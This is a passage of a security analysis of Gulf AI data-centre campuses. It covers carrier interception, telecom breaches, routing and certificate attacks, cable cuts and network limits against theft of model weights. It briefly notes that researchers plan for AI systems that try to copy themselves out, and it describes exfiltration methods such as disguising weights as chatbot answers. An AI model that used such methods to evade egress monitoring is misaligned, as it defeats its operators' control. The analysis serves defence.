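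Traffic between servers is a harder problem. In protected mode on that system, network cards cannot reach the AI processors' memory directly, so data must pass through each server's main processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path this route uses, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link can carry. They did not test transfers between servers, but a training run across thousands of servers would probably slow down badly. A newer standard would let network cards reach the AI processors' memory securely, once the hardware and drivers support it.

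A tenant worried only about taps on the fibre has the simpler option of encrypting traffic in the network cards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes encryption hardware as common in modern cards, which run at up to 800 gigabits per second. The data would still be readable inside each server, but a splitter between two servers would capture only ciphertext.

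The first buildings at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi may contain racks that cannot encrypt all their NVLink traffic. *Secure AI*, from the manufacturer Supermicro, advertises confidential computing on the 72-processor GB300 racks planned there. But Nvidia describes NVLink encryption on Blackwell, the GB300's generation, only for groups of up to eight processors, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls the next generation the first to protect a whole rack. The NVLink connections are copper, so an intruder would have to tamper with the rack itself to tap them.

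The newer Vera Rubin racks have entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now markets the protection directly to frontier developers that run models on other companies' infrastructure. Tech Edition's list of cloud companies adopting it includes SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which plans to train models in Saudi Arabia. Oracle, Core42 and Humain are not on the list, though it may be incomplete. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it will encrypt the links between its servers in Abu Dhabi.

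## Break-ins, rerouting and disconnection

A fibre tap only copies traffic. Someone who controls the carrier's equipment can also switch on its interception functions, reroute traffic, help an attacker pose as the machine at the other end, or cut the line. The carrier's owner can order any of this, while an outsider has to break in first, as spies have done at some of the world's largest carriers.

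### Vodafone Greece

Shortly before the Athens Olympics of August 2004, somebody secretly installed software on Vodafone Greece's phone switches and used it to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the method from parliamentary depositions and technical documents.

The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had built a function into the switches that could copy a call to a police line. Ericsson also sold a management program in which a carrier's staff entered each warrant, so that an auditor could compare the warrants with the active taps. Vodafone received the copying function in a software upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program, so it had no list of warrants to check the taps against.

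The intruders changed 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code on a switch while it was running. Their software started the copying function directly, kept the target numbers in a hidden part of the memory and removed itself from the list of active programs. It sent the copied calls to 14 mobile phones. The intruders did not have to break any encryption, because the network encrypted calls only on the radio link between phone and mast.

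The taps ran for about seven months. Some text messages failed to arrive in January 2005, so Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Ericsson reported the rogue software in March, and Vodafone's chief executive had it removed within days, which probably warned the intruders. The company later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books under its normal retention rules. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

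Prevelakis and Spinellis did not know who was responsible when they published in 2007. The podcast Darknet Diaries lists later reports on the case, including one about a Greek arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, but no trial is known to have settled the question.

Vodafone was not using the copying function at all, which is the worrying part for a campus tenant. Any carrier whose routers can intercept traffic has to guard that ability and regularly check for taps that nobody ordered. A tenant can ask e& or stc whether they do this, but probably can't verify the answer.

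### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Western investigators' name for a Chinese state espionage group whose campaign against American carriers came to light in 2024. The group breached AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and reached the systems that carriers use for court-authorised wiretaps, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*. By the end of that year, American officials had counted nine telecom companies as victims. Fortune (2024) reported that the intruders had taken customers' call records and accessed the private communications of "a limited number of individuals".

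Even without the recordings, China could use a wiretap system's list of current targets to learn which of its agents the FBI suspected. How much the group copied from these systems is not publicly established.

The known scale has grown since then. In August 2025 the FBI said it had notified at least 600 organisations of the group's interest in their systems, and that the group had targeted some 80 countries (Defense One (2025)). Neither figure is a count of confirmed breaches.

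#### How the intruders worked

The UAE government has published a useful description of the methods. UAE Cyber Security Council's *Cyber Espionage Targeting Networks Worldwide* (2025) draws on an American-led advisory about Chinese activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. A typical intrusion would go roughly like this:

1. The intruders enter a router or firewall through a known software flaw. The oldest flaw on the council's list dates from 2018.
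2. They create an account for themselves, change the rules about who may connect, and sometimes hide their tools in a separate compartment that certain Cisco routers provide for small programs.
3. They redirect the router's login requests to a server they control, which can give them administrators' passwords.
4. They copy passing packets and send them out through an encrypted tunnel, then clear the logs.
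5. They use trusted connections between companies to enter the next network.

None of this requires rare skill. Foreign spies sometimes use secret flaws, but according to CyberScoop, FBI official Machtinger said this was "not what we saw in Salt Typhoon". Machtinger also said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing".

A compromised router is a poor tool for stealing model weights, even if the tenant hasn't encrypted them, and administrators' passwords would be a better target. Suppose the intruders can send out 1 gigabit per second unnoticed. A million call records of 200 bytes each would take less than two seconds, but a five-terabyte checkpoint would take 11 hours, and the router would need somewhere to store it in the meantime.

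#### Findings from 2026

T-Mobile fared better than its rivals because it noticed the intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The American government was warned about such weaknesses in 2022, two years before the campaign became public. The warning described the situation as "perilous", according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026).

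The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, still had equipment and network connections in the United States after losing their American licences or failing to get them. They remained because regulators had limited what they could sell but had not made them leave. The committee also found odd internet routes that coincided with major Chinese hacks. DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that one of the carriers' networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

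The Russian security site SecurityLab put the number of cases at 109,000 in seven years and called them traffic interceptions (Antipov (2026), in *109 тысяч случаев за семь лет*). The committee's own summary refers only to anomalous routing. A network can appear on a route because it forwards packets for another company, and many strange routes come from typing errors. The findings are good evidence that state-owned carriers could have helped the hackers, but much weaker evidence that they did.

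### Break-ins at Gulf carriers

Several security companies have reported attacks on telecom companies in the region, but the public evidence about e&, du and stc is thin.

The clearest named cases date from 2021. The Israeli company ClearSky reported on a group it called Lebanese Cedar and linked to Hezbollah. The Hacker News' *Lebanese Cedar APT* (2021) listed Etisalat, Mobily and the Saudi internet provider SaudiNet among the victims. The article's list of affected countries included Egypt, where Etisalat had a subsidiary, but not the UAE, so the Etisalat victim may have been outside the UAE. ClearSky's summary, *"Lebanese Cedar" APT*, describes about 250 servers as "apparently breached", most likely web servers running old versions of office and database software. An attacker on such a server would still have to get into the carrier's core network before copying any customer's traffic.

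Later that year, researchers linked an Iranian group called Lyceum to attacks on telecom companies and internet providers in Saudi Arabia and three other countries but did not name the victims, according to The Hacker News' *Iran's Lyceum Hackers Target Telecoms, ISPs in Israel, Saudi Arabia, and Africa* (2021).

Chinese groups have been active in the region too. *Salt Typhoon targeting telecommunications with new backdoor*, an advisory from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, lists the Middle East among Salt Typhoon's targets. In early 2023 SentinelLabs saw the first stages of attacks on Middle Eastern carriers and thought a Chinese espionage group was very probably responsible (Global Security Mag's *Operation Tainted Love*). Those attacks failed, according to SC Media's *Middle East telecom providers subjected to Chinese cyberespionage attacks*.

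Attackers broke into an unnamed Middle Eastern telecom company in July 2025, according to *ToolShell Used to Compromise Telecoms Company in Middle East*. They used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, two days after Microsoft had released a fix. They installed several hidden access tools and tried to collect passwords. The investigators were confident that the attackers were based in China but could not tie them to one group.

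The most troubling campaign for a campus tenant may be the one described in Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026). BPFdoor is a program that hides in the core of a Linux server's operating system and opens no connection of its own. It examines arriving packets until one contains a secret sequence of bytes, then gives the sender control of the server. Some versions used the name of a real hardware-monitoring program from HPE, whose servers are common in mobile networks. The intruders could therefore stay in a carrier for years without generating suspicious traffic. The campaign was mainly in the Middle East and Asia, according to Paganini's *China-linked Red Menshen APT deploys stealthy BPFDoor implants in telecom networks* (2026). No Gulf carrier is known to have confirmed an infection.

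Foreign groups have repeatedly attacked Gulf telecom companies and got into at least one in the wider region. There is no public proof that any of them reached a Gulf carrier's interception system or a campus link, but Gulf carriers disclose little about security and skilled intruders leave few traces. A tenant should therefore plan for the possibility that a foreign state already has access to its carrier's network.

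### Chinese equipment in Gulf networks

e&, du and stc all bought 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, alongside European suppliers. The United States objected strongly enough to make the issue part of its talks on selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE, which the UAE suspended in December 2021. American officials worry that Chinese law can oblige Huawei to help with intelligence work, and that the company's engineers install and update equipment that carries sensitive traffic.

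In 2020 American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interception functions that manufacturers build for law enforcement. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish evidence of a specific case. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update at an Australian carrier in 2012. According to Bloomberg's sources, the code recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself within days. Huawei denied this too, and nobody has published the code.

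British inspectors, who had unusual access to Huawei's software, reported serious defects in 2019 but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. Defects caused by careless programming can still help an intruder. Using Western equipment does not remove the risk, since three of the five flaws on the UAE council's list were in Cisco's software.

How much the Chinese equipment matters to a campus depends on which part of the network it is in. A Huawei antenna on a mast in Dubai never handles traffic on a leased line from Abu Dhabi to Kalba, but a Huawei optical terminal or backbone router could. The carriers have not published an inventory of their equipment. MEA Tech Watch's *e& UAE Achieves World's First Dual-800GE IP+DWDM Breakthrough* describes a trial of faster links for EMIX, the e& gateway that sells internet transit across the Middle East, but does not name the equipment's manufacturer.

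As far as is publicly known, the American government has put more pressure on the campus developers than on the carriers. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, G42 gave up its Chinese technology after American pressure, and Washington approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain on condition that they met strict security and reporting rules. It is unclear whether those rules cover the equipment on the fibre outside the campuses. A tenant could ask for a list of equipment manufacturers along its route, but it would protect its data better by encrypting it before it reaches the first carrier device.

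### From the network to the endpoint

Properly encrypted traffic is of little use to an attacker who controls only the network. The attacker can instead try to impersonate or take over an endpoint by diverting traffic, forging an identity or installing malicious software.

#### False routes

Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Routers normally accept these announcements and follow the one with the smallest block that contains the destination address. If an AI company announces a block of 1,024 addresses in Abu Dhabi and a network elsewhere falsely announces 256 of them, most routers that receive the false announcement will send traffic for those 256 addresses to that network.

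The campus's own carrier doesn't need a false route, because the traffic already passes through it. A false route is more useful to a distant carrier or an intruder on one of that carrier's routers. Either one can record the traffic and pass it on, and users may notice only a small delay.

An attacker can also use a false route to obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's website. A certificate authority, the company that vouches for a website's identity, often checks an applicant by requesting a particular file from the site. If the attacker diverts that request to their own machine, the authority finds the file there and issues the certificate. In 2022 thieves did this to a server of the South Korean company Kakao and stole about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

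The main defence is authenticated routing. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. This stops the simple false route in the example if the networks along the way check the records, but it does not stop an attacker who falsely claims to have a path to the correct network. Newer methods that also check the path are still being adopted.

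Since September 2025, certificate authorities have also had to check each applicant from several places on the internet. This protects against a false route that affects only part of the world, but it would not stop a carrier that provides a campus's only connection, because every check passes through that carrier. An AI company can avoid the problem by requiring authorities to check its address records, which it can keep on servers outside the Gulf, instead of a file on a machine in Abu Dhabi.

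#### False certificates and DarkMatter

A browser accepts certificates from more than a hundred organisations, and nearly all of them can issue one for any website. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a certificate for Google. Somebody then used it to spy on around 300,000 people in Iran, whose encrypted connections ended at a machine the spy controlled.

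The UAE company DarkMatter sold cybersecurity services, largely to the Emirati government. In 2017 it asked Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to trust it directly as a certificate authority. Browsers already accepted its certificates because another authority, QuoVadis, had vouched for it.

In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff at DarkMatter had helped the UAE hack the phones and computers of activists, journalists and foreign officials. The company denied involvement in improper hacking. In July Mozilla refused DarkMatter's application to become a trusted certificate authority and blocked the company's certificates that Firefox already accepted. Google soon did the same in its own products.

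Nobody had publicly shown that DarkMatter had issued a false certificate. Its defenders argued that Mozilla should judge it by its audits, which it had passed, and that its one known technical fault was minor. Its certificates' serial numbers contained 63 random bits instead of the required 64, a mistake several larger authorities had also made. Mozilla decided the risk to users was too great, since a single false certificate could expose people before anyone noticed. The hacking allegations gained support in 2021, when three former DarkMatter employees agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges over their work for the UAE.

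A similar argument arose over Etisalat in 2010, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the American carrier Verizon to consider revoking a certificate that let Etisalat vouch for websites. Verizon is not known to have done so.

An AI company can protect its own links completely by running a private certificate authority and setting its machines to trust no other. The machines would then reject a certificate from DarkMatter or Etisalat. The company can also pin keys, so that a program accepts only particular keys for a given service. Pinning works well in a phone app, but a company that loses a pinned key can lock out its own users.

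For that reason, browsers no longer let ordinary websites pin keys. Instead, the main browsers require certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs. The AI company can search the logs for certificates it did not request and have them revoked, but somebody may have used one before then.

#### Tampered updates and the BlackBerry "upgrade"

In July 2009 Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers in the UAE, reportedly about 145,000 people, a message offering software to improve the phone's performance. Many installed it. The program tried to register with a central server, which was overloaded by so many phones connecting at once. The phones kept retrying, which drained their batteries, and annoyed customers began to ask what the program did.

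Programmers who examined the software found that it could forward copies of a user's outgoing email on a remote command. It bore the name of SS8, an American company that makes interception systems. RIM, which made the phones, said it had not authorised the program and published a tool to remove it. Etisalat maintained that the software was meant to improve the switch between 2G and 3G coverage.

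Index on Censorship's *UAE* (2010) described Etisalat's program as surveillance software that let officials read and store users' emails. The program had that ability, and its published code is strong evidence against Etisalat's explanation. It is less clear whether anyone used it to collect email before the battery problem exposed it. There is also no public proof that the government ordered it, though a state-controlled carrier would have had little reason of its own to read customers' email.

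The program could read messages on the phone itself, so the encryption between the phone and RIM's servers did not stop it. The carrier installed it without exploiting a technical flaw. It had its customers' numbers and trust, and BlackBerry phones let users install programs from other companies.

Campus servers often install software, including operating systems, Nvidia drivers and network card firmware. A careful operator accepts only updates that the vendor has signed with a private key. If the carrier changes even a single bit in transit, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the file.

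Signatures leave some gaps. An attacker could replay an old, validly signed update that has a known flaw, so servers should refuse to install earlier versions. A carrier could also block new updates to keep a flaw open. Operators can detect this if the manufacturer regularly publishes a signed list of current versions that expires on a set date. The hardest case is a break-in at the manufacturer. In 2020 Russian spies inserted code into a product of the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers received it with a valid signature.

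| Attack | Defence that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False announcement of a campus's addresses | Authenticated routing | Someone fakes the path, or a carrier on the real path diverts the traffic |
| False certificate on the operator's own links | Private certificate authority or pinned keys | Someone steals the genuine key from a machine |
| False certificate shown to a user | Pinned keys in an app; public logs for browsers | The user is exposed until someone notices the certificate |
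| Changed software update | Signed updates that refuse older versions | The manufacturer itself is compromised |

A large AI company can put all of these in place without the carrier's permission, though authenticated routing also depends on other networks. Small companies that build services on the models are more likely to leave one out.

### When the carrier slows or cuts a link

Encryption does not stop a carrier from cutting a connection. The carrier can switch off the equipment at its end, unplug a fibre or stop announcing the campus's addresses. On an internet link it can also block one service by its addresses, without decrypting anything. Carriers in the UAE did something similar for years when they blocked WhatsApp calls but allowed its text messages.

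Slowing a link is harder to detect than cutting it. Most large transfers use TCP, a protocol that treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and reduces its speed. For the traditional versions of TCP, the speed of one connection is roughly:

speed = 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √*p*)

where *p* is the share of packets lost. Take a route from Abu Dhabi to Virginia with a round trip of 200 milliseconds and packets that hold 1,460 bytes of data. If the carrier drops one packet in 1,000, each connection slows to about 2.3 megabits per second. A thousand connections together would manage 2.3 gigabits per second, so a five-terabyte checkpoint that should take 100 seconds would take almost five hours.

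If the carrier deliberately dropped packets, the tenant would see a loss rate that a dirty connector could also cause. Some newer versions of TCP react much less to lost packets, and a company that owns both ends of the connection can use one. On a leased wavelength, the carrier would have to disturb the light or the frames in its own terminal. The tenant's encryptors would record the errors, but not whether they were deliberate.

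The owner has strong political reasons not to do any of this, and the tenant could send many of its users to other campuses. The option is more useful as a threat, as it was in the 2010 BlackBerry dispute. A hostile neighbour has fewer reasons to hold back.

### What cable cuts and war have done so far

Around 200 undersea cables are damaged every year, mostly by anchors and fishing. Traffic usually moves to other cables, and repair ships fix the damage. Rerouting and repair are harder when several cables break at once in dangerous waters, which has happened twice in the Red Sea.

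In 2024 a ship that the Houthis had attacked dragged its anchor and damaged three cables, which took six months to repair. Four more cables broke in September 2025. Three of them took five months to repair, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026). CSIS counts four damaged cables in 2024 and estimates that the damage disrupted about a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Mauldin's figure of three is probably more reliable, because his employer, TeleGeography, tracks cables as its business.

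The 2025 cuts slowed connections without disconnecting any Gulf country. The monitoring group NetBlocks reported degraded service in several countries, including India and Pakistan. Microsoft warned its cloud users of longer delays for traffic through the Middle East, then reported within about a day that it had rerouted traffic and no longer saw a problem. The Associated Press reported that du customers and Etisalat customers both complained of slow connections, so having lines from both carriers would not necessarily have helped.

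The added delay depends mainly on distance. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre per millisecond, so a 10,000-kilometre detour adds 100 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user would hardly notice, because an answer takes several seconds to write. Congestion is worse, because everyone else's traffic is diverted onto the same routes. Ooredoo's chief executive told Hancock that data flows grow by about 30% a year and that nobody had added capacity in five to seven years. At that rate, traffic almost quadruples in five years, which leaves less room for diverted data.

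#### The war of 2026

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, made the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz simultaneously dangerous for the first time, according to Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026). In April, Iran described the strait's cables as a vulnerable point for the region's digital economy, and many took this as a threat (Reuters' *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026)).

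The March strikes on AWS's buildings caused the severe outages, disabling two of its three zones in the UAE and disrupting several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem. AWS told customers to restore from backups elsewhere and send traffic to other regions, but *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that some government agencies, banks and hospitals could not legally move their data abroad. Emirati ministries that rely on Stargate UAE could face the same problem, even if OpenAI had enough free processors in Europe.

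The cables held up better. Neither Mauldin in March nor FastNetMon's *The Strait of Hormuz & Beyond* (2026) in April described a cut cable in the strait. FastNetMon concluded that the Gulf remained connected. It also reported congestion on the AAE-1 cable and an unrepaired electrical fault on SEA-ME-WE 5, but gave no measurements.

The campuses depend less on Hormuz than commentators have tended to suggest. Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries* lists Fibre in the Gulf and SEA-ME-WE 6 among the cables essential to Stargate UAE, but neither was finished. According to Mauldin, most of the UAE's undersea cables land at Fujairah, outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia gets the vast majority of its international capacity through its Red Sea coast. Stargate UAE is therefore less exposed to a blockade of Hormuz than a campus in Qatar would be, and the Houthis are a greater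 threat to the Saudi sites than a blockade is.

Repairs are the weaker point. The UAE company e-Marine maintains the Gulf's cables, and only one of its five ships was inside the strait in March. The Arab News column *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reported that repair ships had largely stopped work. e-Marine belongs to the state-controlled group e&, which can therefore influence how soon a broken cable returns to service, even in peacetime.

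### Whose network carries the diverted traffic

After a cable breaks, routers look for another path within seconds or minutes. On the public internet, each network operator chooses where to send traffic next, usually based on price and existing contracts, without asking the AI company which countries it trusts. The company's traffic may therefore pass through countries that were not on the route when it assessed the risks.

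If the cables between the UAE and Europe failed in the southern Red Sea, a carrier could send data overland across Saudi Arabia to Jeddah and join a cable there, north of the damage. stc could then observe or interrupt Emirati traffic, because it runs the national fibre network that FastNetMon describes as the main bypass. Another land system runs for 1,400 kilometres along the Gulf states' power lines. A route through Kuwait, Iraq and Turkey would involve three more governments.

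A tenant should not rely yet on Google's Blue-Raman system, which crosses Jordan and Israel. FastNetMon describes the system as fully operational, but Mauldin lists its Raman section among the projects on hold. He also warns that land routes may not have enough capacity to replace the undersea cables.

A spy could cause such a detour to move traffic past an existing tap. A leaked NSA presentation, which the computer scientist Sharon Goldberg analysed in 2017, used Yemen as an example of how to "shape" traffic by changing routes. Cutting a cable would be a crude way to get the same result, and no public evidence suggests that anyone cut the Red Sea cables for this purpose.

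A detour lets more people see the timing and volume of traffic, but it does not expose the contents if they are well encrypted. A tenant that leases a line should have the contract list the countries the backup route may cross, and should test the encryption on that route before it is needed. If the only available route crosses a country the tenant distrusts, the tenant can keep answering users and postpone transfers of model weights, since a checkpoint can usually wait a day.

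### How much a backup can carry

A second carrier is a good backup if it uses different ducts, a different landing station and different cables. If two lines fail independently for 20 hours a year each, both will be down together for less than three minutes a year on average. A shared cause that disables both for ten hours every five years adds an average of two hours a year, more than 40 times as much.

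e& and du could have physically separate lines and still share a cause, because the same federal fund controls both. A government order could disconnect them on the same afternoon. In Saudi Arabia, stc's rivals must obey the same regulator as stc. A second carrier is therefore mainly insurance against accidents and attacks.

Satellites avoid the carriers' fibre, and some can pass data between themselves by laser before sending it to the ground in another country. But their capacity is small for a campus. Amazon advertises a business terminal that sends up to 400 megabits per second. SpaceX has offered a much larger ground station of about 10 gigabits per second. The table compares them with leased lines, assuming that each answer to a user needs 60 kilobits per second, as in the earlier estimate for text without extra padding:

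| Backup | Outgoing capacity | Time to send a five-terabyte checkpoint | Users receiving answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business satellite terminal | 0.4 gigabits per second | 28 hours | About 6,700 |
| Large satellite ground station | 10 gigabits per second | 67 minutes | About 167,000 |
| One wavelength from a second carrier | 100 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | About 1.7 million |
| One faster wavelength | 400 gigabits per second | 100 seconds | About 6.7 million |

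The figures are for a backup that works at full speed and carries nothing else. Padding each answer to hide its pattern would cut the number of users to less than a sixth.

Satellite capacity is also expensive. In 2023 SpaceX listed capacity from its large station at $75,000 a month for each gigabit per second, 150 times the price assumed earlier for ordinary internet transit. A large AI company could afford $750,000 a month for ten gigabits per second during an emergency, but serving millions of people this way would make little sense when other campuses could serve them.

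A satellite link is much better suited to remote administration. A few megabits per second would let engineers in the United States monitor the machines, replace keys or shut down the servers while the fibre was cut. The feed that lets American partners check how the chips are used would probably also fit within that bandwidth. The host state could withdraw the operator's frequency licence or jam the signal, so the link would be most dependable when that state was also trying to restore the fibre connection.

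## How much of the weight-theft risk runs through the network

A carrier could help someone steal model weights by copying them as they cross its fibre, by giving an attacker a way into the campus, or by transmitting data already stolen from the machines inside. Encryption protects well against copying in transit, but it doesn't stop a thief inside, who can encrypt the stolen data too. A campus therefore also needs to limit and monitor outgoing traffic.

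### What control of the carrier adds

Reading weights in transit is the most obvious danger and probably the smallest. Weights cross the carrier's fibre only when a developer delivers a new model or moves a checkpoint, and a careful tenant encrypts them before they reach the carrier's equipment. To read them, the carrier would need either a mistake by the tenant, such as using a managed line it wrongly believed e& had encrypted, or a way to decrypt a recording while the model was still valuable. A developer worried about either can fly the weights in on encrypted drives.

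Control of the carrier also gives an attacker only a modest advantage in breaking into the campus. The carrier can see when and from where administrators connect, hold back a security update, or tamper with any router it manages on the tenant's premises. But attackers who control no carrier can still use stolen passwords, software flaws and bribed employees, and they can probe a public chatbot for flaws from anywhere on the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, recommends as basic protections that staff who work with the weights connect only from an internal network or through an encrypted tunnel, and that they confirm their identity with a physical security key. A password captured on the line would then not be enough to log in.

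A cooperative carrier could help a thief most with moving stolen data out of the building. The thief might be a dishonest engineer, a foreign state that has taken over a server, or the model itself, since some security researchers now plan for AI systems that try to copy themselves out. The carrier could give any of them a destination a few kilometres away, so the data never crossed an undersea cable, and delete the records afterwards. It could also run an unrecorded fibre into the building, bypassing the tenant's border router.

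The host state may not need the network to steal model weights, because a one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive and G42's staff already work in the building at Stargate UAE. A foreign state that has hacked e& but has nobody in Abu Dhabi depends much more on the network.

### How long it takes to send a model out

A model with *N* weights, stored at *b* bits each, takes *Nb*/*r* seconds to send at *r* bits per second. A trillion weights at one byte each come to eight trillion bits, which take 20 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

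A thief can shorten these times by shrinking the model before copying it out. Ordinary file compression saves fairly little, because the weights contain few repeating patterns, but rounding each weight to four bits halves a model that stores each weight in one byte. RAND notes that four-bit versions still perform decently. The saving is greater if the thief starts with a checkpoint, because the thief needs only the rounded weights. A 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would shrink to half a terabyte.

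Many models also use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the weights at four bits each is an eighth of the original data. Since thieves will probably find other ways to shrink the data, RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

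| Speed of the outgoing link | All weights at one byte (1 terabyte) | All weights at four bits (500 gigabytes) | RAND's tenfold reduction (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 67 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
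| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

A security team can't react to a theft that takes 20 seconds, but it has a reasonable chance of noticing one that takes weeks. Limiting egress slows the theft and makes the stolen weights less valuable, because the model ages during the transfer. A thief could shorten the transfer by rounding the weights first, but that requires running extra software on the campus machines, which gives the operator another chance to catch the thief.

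The limit on data taken out has to apply to all users combined. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 researchers may each take out one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if the model's effective size were a tenth as large.

### Limits on a campus that serves the public

RAND suggests that, at a high level of security, the data leaving a protected area in a year should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, which corresponds to the slowest speed in the table.

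Stargate UAE could not apply this limit of 13 kilobits per second to its whole internet connection. Bare text at 50 tokens per second takes about two kilobits per second, so the limit would allow six users at a time. It would not allow even one user with the extra data that chatbots normally send alongside each token.

The operator therefore has to put the limit deeper inside the campus, around the machines that hold the weights. These machines could accept questions and return text through a gateway that supports nothing else. RAND suggests building such gateways from special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The campus could then have a fast connection to its users, while the storage servers had no direct route to that connection.

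A thief who controlled the machines behind a text gateway could still get weights through it by disguising them as answers. A million simultaneous answers contain about 2 gigabits per second of bare text. Using 1% of that, the thief could send out the whole model in less than five days, but would need about 10,000 user accounts to receive the data at normal speed. RAND recommends that operators look for large amounts of output that no human could read, and for unusual behaviour spread across many accounts.

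A limit on outgoing data suits a site that only runs trained models better than one that trains them. A site that only runs models has to receive weights but rarely has a reason to send them out, so a large outgoing transfer from its weight storage should set off an alarm. A training site may routinely send checkpoints elsewhere. If the UAE spread its campus over several places and trained one model across them, the sites would have to exchange large updates, making a strict limit at each one very hard to keep.

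### Why the carrier should not do the monitoring

A carrier can measure how much encrypted traffic leaves a campus but usually cannot tell an answer from a piece of a stolen model. Theft is also hard to notice from the volume of traffic on a busy campus. As estimated earlier, answers to a million users at once take up about 60 gigabits per second. A thief who added 100 megabits per second could copy the whole model in 22 hours while increasing traffic by less than 0.2%, far less than it varies between morning and evening.

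Monitoring from outside becomes even less useful if the tenant hides its traffic patterns by keeping the link full with filler data. Stolen data would replace some of the filler, and the total would stay the same. To detect theft, the operator has to count the real data before its equipment adds the filler.

The operator also knows what each machine is supposed to do. A storage server that holds weights has no reason to contact an unfamiliar address, so sending even 1 megabit per second to one would stand out. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are best placed to do this monitoring, since a tenant might want to guard against G42 and the carriers.

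Finally, the carrier could be the accomplice, or intruders could have taken over the systems that produce its alerts. The tenant should not let the carrier enforce the limit either, because whoever controls the equipment can raise it.

The carrier's measurements still have some use as a check on the tenant's logs. If the carrier's equipment counts more data leaving a line than the tenant's router does, either an instrument is wrong or somebody has altered the logs. Neither count would include data on an unrecorded fibre, so someone also has to check the cables by hand.

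RAND suggests that operators test their defences by planting, among the weights, a program that keeps trying to copy itself and reach a computer on the internet. If it succeeds, the operator has found a gap.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and described five levels of protection for model weights. Each level includes the measures below it. The table lists the main network measures:

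| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Network measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights that cross an untrusted network |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Never send readable weights over a public or unencrypted channel; encrypt network traffic by default |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through restricted interfaces, one of which limits output to, for example, 1% of the weights' size a year; watch for unusual traffic |
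| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Use hardware to limit everything that leaves the protected area, for example to 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month can leave in any form, or in sealed devices that cannot output them |

SL1 and SL2 require a tenant to encrypt weights in transit, so a company that let e& read them would fail even the lowest levels. The higher levels mostly concern what an attacker can do after getting in. RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a perfectly encrypted link would not protect weights at a campus where a bribed technician could remove a drive.

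For a one-terabyte model, SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month is looser than SL4's 50 gigabytes a year. But SL5 keeps SL4's limit on continuous connections and requires several people to approve every removal of data from the isolated network.

The protected area at SL4 can be a single device or a whole data centre. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet the requirements. RAND would also bar outside companies from the protected area, which would be awkward in Abu Dhabi, where the landlord presumably has to maintain the power and cooling.

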